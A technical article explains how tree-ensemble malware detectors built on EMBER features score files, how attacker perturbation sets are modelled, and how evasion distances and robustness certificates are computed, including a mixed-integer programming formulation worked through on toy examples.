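# Verifying and training tree-ensemble malware detectors against evasion

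## How tree-ensemble malware detectors work and what a robustness certificate states

A tree-ensemble malware detector turns a file into a list of numbers, runs that list through many decision trees and combines their outputs into a single score. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the detector labels the file malicious. The detectors covered here are static, meaning they read the file without running it, so antivirus software can block a program before it starts. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists malware, phishing and online fraud among the problems security teams use such models for.

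Attackers respond by altering their files. Evasion means changing an input after the model has been trained so that the model gives it the wrong label. Testing a detector against known attacks shows only whether those attacks work. Formal verification tries to prove that no change within a stated limit can flip the label. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015), an early landmark for tree ensembles, showed how to compute the smallest change to an input's feature values that flips its label. Later researchers have built faster verifiers and developed training methods that make the smallest successful change larger.

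### From a Windows program to a feature vector

Windows programs and libraries come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file opens with headers, which record details such as the target machine, the size of the code and the address where execution starts. A section table follows, then the sections, which hold code, data and resources. The file also lists the functions it imports from Windows libraries, and those names give a fair idea of what the program can do.

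*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) describes a way to turn an executable file into numbers that much later work has adopted. Some of the features require no knowledge of the file format. The byte histogram counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs and divides by the total. In the paper's example file, which is 33,334 bytes long, the zero byte occurs 3,818 times, so the first histogram feature is about 0.115. A second histogram pairs byte values with local entropy, which measures how random a stretch of the file looks and is high for compressed or encrypted code. String features include the number of readable strings, their average length and the number of web addresses.

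The remaining features come from parsing the file. Header fields such as the code size go in more or less directly. Imports are harder because programs import different numbers of functions, while a tree needs a vector of fixed length. Anderson and Roth use the hashing trick, in which a hash function assigns each pair of library and function name to one of 1,024 slots, and the slots become the features. Library names get a separate 256 slots and exported functions get 128. Section names are hashed too, with 50 slots each for section size, entropy and size in memory. Two functions can land in the same slot, so different import lists can produce the same vector. One edit can also change several features, since adding an import changes both a slot and the import count. The full vector has 2,351 entries.

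### How the trees score a vector

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a fixed number and sends the input left or right, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a value. A leaf's box is the set of feature ranges that lead to it. The ensemble adds the values of the leaves the input reaches, one per tree, and compares the sum with the decision threshold.

A detector with three trees and two features is small enough to work by hand. Let the first feature be the entropy of the code section divided by 8, its maximum in bits per byte, and the second the number of imported functions divided by 200. The trees, invented for this example, are:

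- Tree 1: if entropy is at most 0.85, the value is −0.9. Otherwise it is +1.4 when imports are at most 0.10, and +0.3 when they are higher.
- Tree 2: +0.8 if imports are at most 0.08, otherwise −0.6.
- Tree 3: −0.9 if imports are at most 0.03, otherwise +0.5.

A malicious file has an entropy of 7.2 bits and 12 imported functions, which gives the vector (0.90, 0.06). In tree 1 it fails the entropy test, passes the import test and collects +1.4. Tree 2 adds 0.8 and tree 3 adds 0.5. The sum is 2.7, and with a threshold of zero the detector labels the file malicious. Because there are so few thresholds, one table holds every score the detector can ever produce:

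| | imports ≤ 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.10 | above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entropy > 0.85 | 1.3 | **2.7** | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| entropy ≤ 0.85 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Real detectors often report a score between 0 and 1 instead of a raw sum. LightGBM, the library behind the EMBER models, passes the sum s through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−s), which turns a sum of 2.7 into a score of about 0.94. The score always increases with the sum, so a threshold on the score is equivalent to a threshold on the sum, and a verifier can work with the sum alone.

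The two main kinds of tree ensemble are random forests and boosted trees. A random forest trains its trees independently, each on a random sample of the training data and with random subsets of the features, and averages their outputs. Boosting trains trees one after another, each correcting the errors that the existing ones still make, and adds up their outputs. The difference hardly matters for verification, since an average is a sum divided by a constant.

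Inside each tree the training algorithm is greedy. At every node it tries the available features and thresholds, and keeps the split with the highest gain. XGBoost, another widely used boosting library, computes the gain as

½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ) ] − γ

where G and H are the sums of the first and second derivatives of the loss over the training points at the node, L and R mark the points that go left and right, and λ and γ penalise complexity. The gain depends only on which points end up on which side. A threshold that clears a malicious training file by a hair scores exactly as well as one that leaves a wide gap, and so ordinary training has no reason to put thresholds where they are hard to cross.

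### EMBER and EMBER2024

Anderson and Roth published their feature set with a dataset, the Endgame Malware Benchmark for Research, the first large public collection with both malicious and benign files. They could not share the programs because of licences and safety concerns, so they released features and file hashes for 1.1 million PE files. The training set has 300,000 malicious, 300,000 benign and 300,000 unlabelled files, and the test set has 200,000 newer files. As a baseline, they trained a LightGBM model with default settings, which took three hours on a laptop.

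The most important measure of a malware detector is its detection rate at a very low false-positive rate, the share of benign files that it flags. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a computer with 100,000 harmless files would produce a thousand false alarms. With a score threshold of 0.871, the EMBER baseline detected 92.99% of the malware at a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Loosening the limit to 1% raised detection to 98.2%. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, reached 92.2% and 97.3% on the same files at the same two limits, after ten days of training on two graphics processors.

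These figures make the detector look somewhat better than it is. Anderson and Roth labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it, and benign only if none did, and they themselves called the dataset relatively easy. CrowdStrike, which employs one of the dataset's creators, adds in its post *EMBER2024* (2025) that the near-perfect baseline left researchers little room to show that a new method was better. A second release has files from 2018 and uses a revised vector of 2,381 features. Its creators picked the files to be harder to classify, according to Elastic, which hosts the original code and archived the repository in April 2026.

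The current benchmark is *EMBER2024*, for which Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files between September 2023 and December 2024. The files are in six formats, including Android apps and PDF documents. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing. A file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it, a much looser rule than the old one. The collection leaves out near-duplicates from the same week.

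| | EMBER (files up to 2017) | EMBER2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 1.1 million | 3.2 million |
| Features | 2,351 | 2,568 |
| LightGBM baseline | 100 trees, 31 leaves each | 500 trees, 64 leaves each |
| Detection at 1% false positives | 98.2% | 94.48% |

The newer model in the last row faces different file types and harder labels, and most of the features are zero for files outside the PE format, so the drop does not mean that the model is worse. The challenge set is more informative. It contains 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal missed at first. Joyce and colleagues mixed them with the benign test files and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The baseline scored 0.57, compared with more than 0.99 on the ordinary test set. As far as anyone knows, nobody had tailored these files to the LightGBM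 model, so an attacker who targets it directly should do even better.

### Why boosted trees are still in use

Tree ensembles are still worth verifying because they remain competitive with deep networks at malware detection, even though deep networks have displaced hand-made features for images and text. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert et al., 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors, all trained on the same EMBER files from 2017 or earlier. Boosted trees on EMBER features ranked first in accuracy on the test set, in accuracy on files from 2019 to 2022, and in resistance to a set of attacks that rewrite or inject bytes. Their overall score was only slightly higher than that of a byte-reading network, at 0.86 against 0.85. The trees were also the only model in the comparison to use engineered features, so the result cannot separate the effect of the features from that of the trees.

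*Evaluating Ensemble and Deep Learning Models for Static Malware Detection* (Abedin and Mehrub, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the trees because it keeps the features fixed and varies the model. On the 2018 EMBER features, LightGBM and XGBoost both passed 96% accuracy, ahead of TabNet, a neural network for tables, and far ahead of a nearest-neighbour classifier at about 81%. The nearest-neighbour classifier may have trailed so far because EMBER vectors mix file sizes in the millions with byte shares below one and thousands of mostly empty hash slots. These differences in scale distort the distances it measures between vectors, but they don't affect the threshold tests in a tree.

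Language models have done little to change this so far. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) still treats LightGBM on EMBER features as the reference detector, and cites a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading decompiled code, reached 80.1% accuracy against 98.5% for XGBoost. The paper's own system feeds a language model's answers about a file into boosted trees. New work also uses EMBER2024. It is the main dataset in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026), which does not evaluate evasion.

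Trees are not necessarily the best model for tabular data in general. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a pretrained network that beat boosted trees, even those tuned for eight hours, on 13 datasets with up to a million rows and 200 features. EMBER2024 has more than twelve times as many features, and it is an open question whether the network would still beat trees there.

### Why gradients do not help

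Most research on evasion developed around neural networks, where an attacker can use the gradient of the score to decide which way to move each input. This doesn't work on the three-tree detector in the table, because its gradient is zero within each cell, where the score is constant, and undefined at the borders where the score jumps. For a file at (0.90, 0.06), the gradient gives no indication that lower entropy would help. Larger ensembles have far more cells, but the score is still constant within each one.

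The same obstacle prevents the standard verifiers from working on trees. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the efficient methods for neural networks mostly replace each curved activation function with simple bounds, and a tree has no such functions to bound. Attackers can get around the problem. For example, the attacks in EXE-Bench use a genetic algorithm that generates variants of a file and needs only the detector's outputs.

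Because the score is constant within a cell, testing one point per cell is enough to cover the infinitely many vectors inside it. Verification therefore becomes a search over a finite, but often very large, number of combinations of leaves. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an input with a given label is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general, so no algorithm can be fast on every ensemble unless P = NP.

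### Evasion distance and certificates

Proving anything about evasion requires first defining what the attacker can do. The perturbation set of an input x is the set of all feature vectors that we assume the attacker can reach from x. The most common choice in the literature is a box, in which every feature may move by up to a budget ε in either direction. The box contains all vectors within L-infinity distance ε of x, where L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single feature. Other measures count the changed features (L0), add up the sizes of the changes (L1) or take the ordinary straight-line distance (L2), and a cost model can weight changes to each feature differently.

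The minimal evasion distance r* is the size of the smallest change that flips the label. In the notation of Chen and colleagues,

r* = min ‖δ‖∞ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

where f is the classifier, δ the change to the feature vector and x an input that f labels correctly. For the malicious file at (0.90, 0.06), the table gives the answer. All four cells in the upper row have positive scores, so the attacker must bring entropy down to 0.85, a change of 0.05. That alone leaves a score of 0.4. With the same budget, however, the attacker can also raise imports to 0.09, and the score falls to −1.0. Hence r* = 0.05. It takes both features to get there, although neither change would have succeeded by itself.

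The decision threshold is part of f, so changing it can change r*. Suppose the operator wants fewer false alarms and adopts the EMBER threshold of 0.871, which corresponds to a sum of about 1.91. The file still counts as malicious at 2.7, but the neighbouring cell, with a score of 1.3, now counts as benign. Pushing imports just past 0.08 therefore evades detection, and the evasion distance drops from 0.05 to 0.02 with no change to the trees.

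We cannot draw the table for a large ensemble, so we have to bound r* from above and below. A successful attack gives an upper bound. For example, an attacker might find the vector (0.82, 0.13), which the original detector scores at −1.0, below its threshold of zero. The larger of the two feature changes is 0.08, so r* is at most 0.08. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better attack may exist. Likewise, the robustness results in EXE-Bench show how the detectors performed against particular attacks, with at most 500 queries each, and do not guarantee robustness against others.

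Verifiers give lower bounds on r*. A certificate is a proof that no vector in the perturbation set flips the label, so a certificate for the box of size ε shows that r* is greater than ε. One crude way to obtain it is to find the lowest leaf value the attacker could reach in each tree separately, then add these values up. For any budget below 0.03, the sum is at least 1.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.3, which is positive, so the file is safe. At a budget of 0.03, the attacker can reach the low leaf of tree 3, and the sum falls to 1.4 − 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.1. The method can no longer certify the file, even though no evasion exists below a budget of 0.05, because it combines a leaf that requires imports above 0.08 with one that requires them at or below 0.03, and no file satisfies both.

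A verifier of this sort is sound, which means that it never certifies an input for which an evasion exists. It is not complete, so it may fail to certify some inputs for which no evasion exists, however long it runs. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models (2019)* describes a verifier that is both sound and complete. It translates the trees and the robustness property into a logical formula, and a solver then either proves the property or returns a counterexample. A defender cannot give up soundness, because an unsound verifier could certify files that an attacker can modify to evade the detector. Incompleteness only makes a detector look weaker than it is. A verifier that is both sound and complete can also find r* to any desired precision by repeating the check with larger and smaller budgets.

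Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, distinguish stability, where the label stays the same across the whole perturbation set, from robustness, where the label is also correct. The distinction matters because a detector that labels every file malicious would be certified stable on every input but useless. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs proven robust, meaning that the model classifies them correctly and they have a certificate. Suppose a detector classifies 95 of 100 test files correctly, a verifier certifies 60 of those 95, and an attack defeats 25 of the other 35. The certified accuracy is 60%, but the true share of robust files could be as high as 70% because 10 files are neither certified nor defeated.

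Certified accuracy summarises proofs about individual files. A new file, even a variant of an old one, needs its own run of the verifier unless its feature vector lies inside a set that already has a certificate.

Each proof also concerns feature vectors, not programs. Kantchelian and colleagues work in feature space, as does most research on verifying trees, and the box around a vector only approximates what a malware author can do. Many vectors in the box correspond to no working program, so a detector can fail certification because of an evasion that nobody could build. It is more dangerous when the box leaves out changes an attacker can make. Padding a file with a few megabytes of harmless data changes its size, byte histogram and entropy features together, probably by more than a small budget allows. If so, the new vector lies outside the box, and the certificate, though still valid,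 does not cover it.

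## Describing what the attacker can change

Before running a verifier, the defender has to choose the perturbation set, written A(x) for an input x. It should cover every change the attacker can make and as little else as possible. The simplest sets have a single parameter and don't depend on what the features mean. More detailed sets limit how much individual features can change, or score those changes by how difficult they are for the attacker. Defining these sets takes knowledge of malware, and they often make verification harder.

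### Four distances

The usual starting point is a ball, the set of all vectors within some distance ε of x. Take the malicious file from the three-tree example, with an entropy of 7.2 bits and 12 imported functions, or (0.90, 0.06) after scaling. To evade the detector, the attacker must bring entropy down to 0.85 and also either raise imports above 0.08 or cut them to 0.03. If δ_j is the change to feature j, the four common distances work out as follows:

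- L0 is the number of features with δ_j ≠ 0. It fits an attacker who can set a few features to any value, such as the timestamp in a file's header. The example file has an L0 evasion distance of 2.
- L1 is Σ|δ_j|. It fits an attacker who pays in proportion to the amount of change, for instance for every function added to the import table. The smallest evasion is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07.
- L2 is √(Σδ_j²). Large changes count disproportionately, so it favours small shifts in many features, like those from light edits to strings throughout a file. The smallest evasion is √(0.05² + 0.02²), or about 0.054.
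- L-infinity is max|δ_j|. It fits an attacker who shifts many features slightly at once, for instance by repacking a program so that its whole byte histogram changes. The smallest evasion is the r* of 0.05 found earlier.

Kantchelian and colleagues compute evasions for all four distances. They also allow a weighted L0 distance, in which each feature has its own weight and changing the feature by any amount adds that weight to the distance.

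Distances came into wide use in research on images, where a small distance represents a change that people can't see. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to tables of features. A fraudster who changes a payment from $200 to $2,000 makes a very visible change, but the attack still works if the payment gets through. The same goes for malware. Nobody inspects the feature vector by eye, so the attacker is limited by the effort a change takes.

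### Binary features and scaling

Many malware features are binary, such as whether a file has a digital signature, and tree libraries normally split them at 0.5. Suppose a file has no signature, so the feature is 0, and the defender verifies the file with an L-infinity radius of 0.3. The verifier then checks values of this feature only up to 0.3, which all fall on the same side of the split as 0, so the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who adds a signature. The same is true for any radius below 0.5, however easy the feature is to change.

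With a radius above 0.5, every binary feature can flip at once, and every continuous feature on a 0-to-1 scale can move by more than half its range. Few detectors are robust to changes this large. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the L-infinity distance between any two different binary vectors is 1, while minimising L1 or L2 distance amounts to minimising the number of changed features. For binary features, it makes more sense to limit the number of flips or list which features the attacker can flip.

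Scaling is a less obvious problem because it can change r* even when the detector gives every file the same score. The example divides the import count by 200. If the largest count in the training data were 40, scaling to [0,1] would divide by 40 instead. The file's import value would then be 0.30 and the nearest useful threshold 0.40, so r* would double from 0.05 to 0.10.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), a system for attacking neural networks on tabular data, builds the scaling into the distance. It measures distance as max|δ_j/R_j|, where R_j is the range of feature j, and by default lets each numeric feature move by a thirtieth of its range. This makes the convention explicit, but the changes it allows still depend on how the ranges are chosen. If they come from the training data, a single enormous file can stretch the range of the size feature, which lets the attacker add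 far more bytes at the same radius. A radius is easier to judge in raw units. In the example, 0.05 means 0.4 bits of entropy or 10 imports.

### Boxes with separate limits

In their work on cost-aware trees, Chen and colleagues replace the single radius with two limits for each feature:

x′_j ∈ [x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j]

Here l_j is the most the attacker can lower feature j, and h_j is the most they can raise it. Both are zero for features the attacker can't change. For the example file, suppose the attacker can add up to 20 imports but remove none, and can lower the scaled entropy by at most 0.04. The scaled import count then ranges from 0.06 to 0.16, and entropy stays above 0.85. The lowest score in this box is 0.2, which is positive, so the file has a certificate against up to 20 added imports. With an L-infinity ball, the entropy threshold would keep the radius below 0.05, and the certificate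 would cover at most nine added imports.

A detector with thousands of features needs thousands of such limits. To make this manageable, Chen and colleagues sort each direction of change into one of four cost categories, from negligible to high, and assign each category a percentage of the feature's maximum value. They tune the four percentages during training, which is reasonable, but the limits used to verify a model should be based on what attackers can do. Otherwise a defender could raise certified accuracy just by lowering the limits.

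The limits can also depend on the feature's current value, which is useful for modeling attacks that append bytes to a file. If an attacker appends 10,000 zero bytes to the 33,334-byte example file from the EMBER paper, the share of zeros rises from 0.115 to 0.319, and the share of every other byte value falls by 23%. A box for this attack gives the zero byte the interval [0.115, 0.319] and any other byte value j the interval [0.77x_j, x_j], where x_j is its original share. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.05 would cover fewer than 2,000 appended zeros.

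Finally, the limits can depend on the input's class. Malware authors want their files to look benign, but developers of harmless programs have no reason to make them look malicious, so a defender may allow changes only to malicious files. Chen and colleagues give an example of such a rule that also depends on the model's score. If a malicious file scores above 0.9, the attacker can only raise the feature; otherwise, the attacker can move it by 10% either way. Conditions on the score are awkward for verification because retraining the model changes the scores, and therefore what the attacker is allowed to do. Two models' certified accuracies would then refer to different threats.

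### What makes a change expensive

To set limits or weights on changes, the defender has to estimate each change's drawbacks for the attacker. One drawback is expense. Chen and colleagues note that registering a new domain name is cheaper than renting a new server. A change can also disable the attack. For example, a website that secretly mines cryptocurrency on visitors' computers can't drop the hashing function that does the mining. Some changes also attract suspicion, for instance if they require far more activity than a normal user would generate.

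The direction of a change often matters more than its size. Adding unused imports to a program is easy, but removing imports that it needs can break it. Signatures are easier to remove than to add, since anyone can strip one from a file but few can add one from Microsoft. How hard a change is also depends on whether the attacker starts with a benign program and inserts malicious code or starts with malware and disguises it.

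A weighted linear cost turns such estimates into a single number:

c(x, x′) = Σ_j [ w⁺_j · max(x′_j − x_j, 0) + w⁻_j · max(x_j − x′_j, 0) ]

The weight w⁺_j measures how hard it is for the attacker to raise feature j by one unit, and w⁻_j measures how hard it is to lower it by one unit. The perturbation set contains every x′ whose total weighted change is at most a budget B. Suppose the weight is 1 for adding an import, 20 for removing one and 5 for lowering entropy by 0.1 bits. The attacker needs to lower entropy by 0.4 bits, which contributes 20 to the total. Adding five imports brings the total to 25, whereas removing six brings it to 140. Five are needed because the sixteenth import only reaches 0.08 and the file has to exceed that value. The two routes have nearly the same L1 distance, at 0.07 and 0.08.

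Kireev and colleagues also consider whether an attack would be profitable. They define its utility as the gain minus the cost, g − c(x, x′), and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if this is at least some margin τ. When the gain for each input is fixed, this is equivalent to giving that input a cost budget of g − τ. A ransomware author who expects $10,000 from one victim and wants to keep $2,000 would spend up to $8,000 on evasion, far more than someone distributing adware would. Kireev and colleagues tested this approach on card payments, using their own estimates of the cost of switching to another card type, email domain or device. Against undefended models, attackers made an average profit of roughly $10 to $125 per successful attack, depending on the model.

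Changes can also be weighted by the time they take. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* for 30 website features, each with three possible values: suspicious, neutral or legitimate. They assign one unit to a change the attacker can make within a day, such as installing a free security certificate, and four units to a change that takes weeks, such as building up visitor traffic. Because most phishing campaigns last less than three days, a stricter version doesn't allow the attacker to move slow features, such as the age of a domain, all the way to legitimate.

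Allagan and colleagues then took 300 phishing sites that all four of their models had detected and searched for the lowest-cost changes that would let each site evade each model. The models included a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees, with accuracies of 95% to 96.5%. The median evasion cost was only 2 units for every model, and 82% to 96% of the changes were to three low-cost features. Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cost of changing features matters more than the choice of model. They prove that if a certain share of sites can evade a model with one change of the lowest possible cost, then at least that share has a minimal evasion cost no higher than the cost of that change. This is true almost by definition, and the share itself depends on the model. None of the four models was trained against evasion, so the result doesn't show whether a model that relied less on the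 three low-cost features would be harder to evade.

### Rewriting rules and budgets

A linear cost charges the same price for every unit of change. Rewriting rules allow more detail. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *Treant*, describe the attacker by a set of rules R and a total budget K. Each rule names a feature f and has the form

[a, b] → [δ_l, δ_u] at cost k

If the feature's current value is between a and b, the attacker can use k of the budget to add any number between δ_l and δ_u to it. The attacker can apply the rules in any order and as often as the budget allows. The perturbation set A(x) contains every input the attacker can reach this way, including x itself.

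For the example file, suppose one rule lowers entropy by up to 0.1 bits and uses 3 units of the attacker's budget, and another adds up to 10 imports and uses 1 unit. Evasion takes four uses of the entropy rule and one of the import rule, or 13 units, so a budget of 12 isn't enough. Now suppose the entropy rule only applies between 7 and 8 bits, perhaps because the attacker's tool only works on compressed code. Starting from 7.2 bits, the attacker can get down to 7.0 and then to 6.9, where the rule stops applying. The detector's threshold is 6.8 bits, so the attacker can't evade detection with any budget.

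Rules can produce sets of reachable points that no box matches exactly. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, give an example with two features, a starting point of (6, 8) and a budget of 10 units. The attacker can lower the first feature by up to 1, which uses 5 units, and raise the second by up to 1, which uses 4. Two decreases, two increases or one of each fit within the budget, so the attacker can reach (4, 8), (6, 10) or (5, 9). They can't reach (4, 10), which would take 18 units, but any box that contains the other three points also contains that one.

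The drawback is that A(x) no longer has a simple formula, which many verifiers need. Listing the relevant attacks one by one is possible but slow. On an income-prediction dataset, each increase of 20 in the budget roughly tripled the running time, and a budget of 100 took more than 12 hours. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese instead translate the attacker and the tree into a program, and use a static analyser to bound what the program can do. In the two-feature example, the analyser derives that 5 times the number of decreases plus 4 times the number of increases is at most 10. On the income data, it always finished within an hour. Where they could compute the true error rate under attack, their estimates exceeded it by at most 0.02. However, they tested only single trees and left ensembles for later work.

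In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues give each feature one interval of allowed changes and a fixed cost for changing it, and they limit the attacker to a total budget. The perturbation set is then a collection of boxes, one for each group of features whose total cost is within the budget. If every cost is 1, every interval is [−ε, ε] and the budget equals the number of features, the set is an L-infinity ball. If the costs are still 1 but the intervals are unlimited and the budget is m, it is an L0 ball of radius m. The scheme can't express a cost that grows with the size of the change.

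### Can boxes replace rules?

Chen and colleagues argue that their boxes are as expressive as rewriting rules. An interval can depend on the feature's value, as a rule's precondition does, and separate conditions for each category can handle categorical features. They add that training with boxes takes much less computation, because it doesn't have to work through combinations of rules. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese object that L-infinity attackers are convenient for verifiers but don't match realistic threats. Much of that criticism doesn't apply to boxes with separate limits for each feature, which can be asymmetric and can exclude some features. Kireev and colleagues make a stronger objection, that limits on individual features can't capture the total cost of an attack.

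The critics are right on this point, as the unreachable corner (4, 10) shows. A defender can still draw a box around everything a rule-based attacker can reach, and any certificate for the box will be valid for that attacker. But if the attacker can make any one of 50 changes, the box includes making all 50 at once, so many safe files will fail. Chen and colleagues mention total budgets only as future work.

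Their claim holds up better for training. Each split tests only one feature, so the algorithm can choose it based on how far that feature can move, which an interval can usually describe as well as a rule can. The budget becomes important when verifying a whole ensemble, because an evasion may need changes to many features together. Rules also require the defender to justify a precondition, a step size and a cost for each one. For a detector with thousands of features, a box with a few cost categories may be the most detailed model anyone can justify.

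### Dependencies and missing edits

Boxes also let features change independently, but the features of real files often depend on each other. The 256 shares in a byte histogram must sum to one, yet an L-infinity ball of radius 0.001 can contain a vector in which every share has risen by 0.001, for a total of 1.256. A verifier may fail to issue a certificate because of such a vector. The certificates it does issue are still sound, because a proof that covers every vector in the box also covers those that real files can produce.

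This pessimism can be severe. If the attacker in the earlier example appends 10,000 bytes of their choice instead of zeros, any one share could rise by up to 0.23. A box that covers the attack must therefore let all 256 shares rise by about that much at the same time. Requiring the shares to sum to one removes most of the vectors in this box. Kantchelian and colleagues show that an exact solver can handle linear constraints like this one. Their example is a group of binary features of which exactly one must be 1, as when a file has exactly one target machine type.

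Constraints also matter in research on attacks, because an attack that ignores them can appear to succeed by making changes that nobody could carry out. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack designed for images assigned values as high as 247,739 to a categorical feature. A constrained version produced valid values with little extra computing time. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, which is impossible. They automatically extract constraints from the training data to rule out such combinations, and accept a constraint even if up to 1% of the data violates it.

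That tolerance is acceptable in an attack, where an overly strict constraint only makes the attacker miss some evasions, but it would be dangerous in a verifier. A pattern that holds for 99% of training files might reflect the habits of common compilers, and an attacker is free to break it. If the defender excluded all vectors that break the pattern, A(x) would leave out files that the attacker can build. It is safer to add only constraints that follow from the file format or from how the software computes the features.

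Leaving out a possible edit is the more dangerous mistake. If a defender assumes that attackers can't add a valid signature and fixes that feature at 0, the certificate offers no protection against a group that has stolen a signing key. Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands an attack at one cost also withstands it at a higher cost. Allagan and colleagues' figures may overestimate the cost of evasion, because their attacker can only remove signs of phishing. Adding harmless content as well could bring the cost below the 2 units they measured.

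## Computing the exact smallest evasion with mixed-integer programming

For a detector with two features, we could read r* off a table of every possible score. A real model would need far too large a table, so Kantchelian and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which a solver minimises a linear function under linear constraints and some of the variables must be whole numbers. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) cites an estimate that, as solvers have improved, the computing effort for the same problem has fallen by a factor of 10¹¹. The defender only has to translate the trees into constraints, and the solver then returns r* and a feature vector that achieves it.

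### From trees to constraints

The translation is easiest to follow on a new example, with two features on a 0-to-1 scale and three trees that each make a single test:

- Tree A: −1.5 if x1 is at most 0.45, otherwise +1.
- Tree B: +1 if x1 is at most 0.58, otherwise −1.5.
- Tree C: −1.8 if x2 is at most 0.30, otherwise +1.

A positive score means malware. The input (0.50, 0.50) collects +1 from every tree and scores 3.

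Each distinct test in the ensemble gets a binary variable p, which is 1 if the modified input x′ passes the test and 0 if it fails. If twenty trees test whether x1 is at most 0.45, they share one variable. In the example, p1 stands for x1′ ≤ 0.45, p2 for x1′ ≤ 0.58 and p3 for x2′ ≤ 0.30. The feature values don't need variables, because the score depends only on the outcomes of the tests.

Tests on the same feature constrain each other. A value of at most 0.45 is also at most 0.58, so p1 = 1 must force p2 = 1, and the constraint p1 ≤ p2 does this. For a feature with thresholds τ₁ < … < τ_K, the program needs

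p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K

which leaves K + 1 possible combinations, one for each interval between thresholds. Without this ordering, the solver could choose p1 = 1 and p2 = 0, which would put x1 below 0.45 and above 0.58 at the same time. Trees A and B would then both contribute −1.5, and the score would be −2 with x2 unchanged. No real input can do this.

Each leaf also gets a variable l between 0 and 1, which should equal 1 if x′ reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. The leaf variables of a tree add up to 1. At the root, the leaves on the "true" side must add up to p, and those on the "false" side to 1 − p. For a test further down, equality would be too strict because the input may never get there, so Kantchelian and colleagues use two inequalities:

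Σ l (true side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − Σ l (false side)

Tree 1 of the earlier detector shows why. It tests entropy first and checks the import count only for high-entropy files. Let l1 be its low-entropy leaf, l2 the leaf for high entropy and few imports, and l3 the leaf for high entropy and many imports. The constraints are l1 = p_entropy = 1 − (l2 + l3) and l2 ≤ p_imports ≤ 1 − l3. For a low-entropy file, l2 and l3 are 0, so p_imports can take either value. For a high-entropy file with few imports, p_imports = 1 forces l3 to 0, which leaves l2 = 1.

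When the p variables are whole numbers, the leaf variables must be too, so Kantchelian and colleagues leave the leaf variables continuous. A solver enforces whole-number requirements by splitting the problem into cases, so this leaves it fewer variables to split on. A tree with n leaves contains n − 1 tests, so the original EMBER baseline, with 100 trees of 31 leaves, would need at most 3,000 binary variables and 3,100 leaf variables.

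The last constraint requires the detector to misclassify the input. If v_i is the value of leaf i, a malicious input evades detection when Σ v_i·l_i ≤ 0. If the detector uses a different decision threshold, that threshold replaces the zero.

### Solving the example

With a and b for the leaves of trees A and B, c for those of tree C, and the "at most" leaf first in each pair, the program for the smallest L1 evasion is:

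- minimise 0.05·p1 + 0.08·(1 − p2) + 0.20·p3
- test order: p1 ≤ p2
- one leaf per tree: a1 + a2 = 1, b1 + b2 = 1, c1 + c2 = 1
- leaves match tests: a1 = p1, b1 = p2, c1 = p3
- wrong label: −1.5·a1 + a2 + b1 − 1.5·b2 − 1.8·c1 + c2 ≤ 0
- p1, p2 and p3 are 0 or 1, and the leaf variables lie between 0 and 1

The objective adds up the distances to the thresholds that x′ has crossed. Lowering x1 to 0.45 takes a change of 0.05, raising it past 0.58 takes 0.08, and lowering x2 to 0.30 takes 0.20. Three intervals for x1 and two for x2 give six consistent cases:

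| x1′ | x2′ | p1, p2, p3 | Score | L-infinity | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 0.45 | above 0.30 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 to 0.58 | above 0.30 | 0, 1, 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| above 0.58 | above 0.30 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| at most 0.45 | at most 0.30 | 1, 1, 1 | **−2.3** | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 to 0.58 | at most 0.30 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| above 0.58 | at most 0.30 | 0, 0, 1 | **−2.3** | 0.20 | 0.28 |

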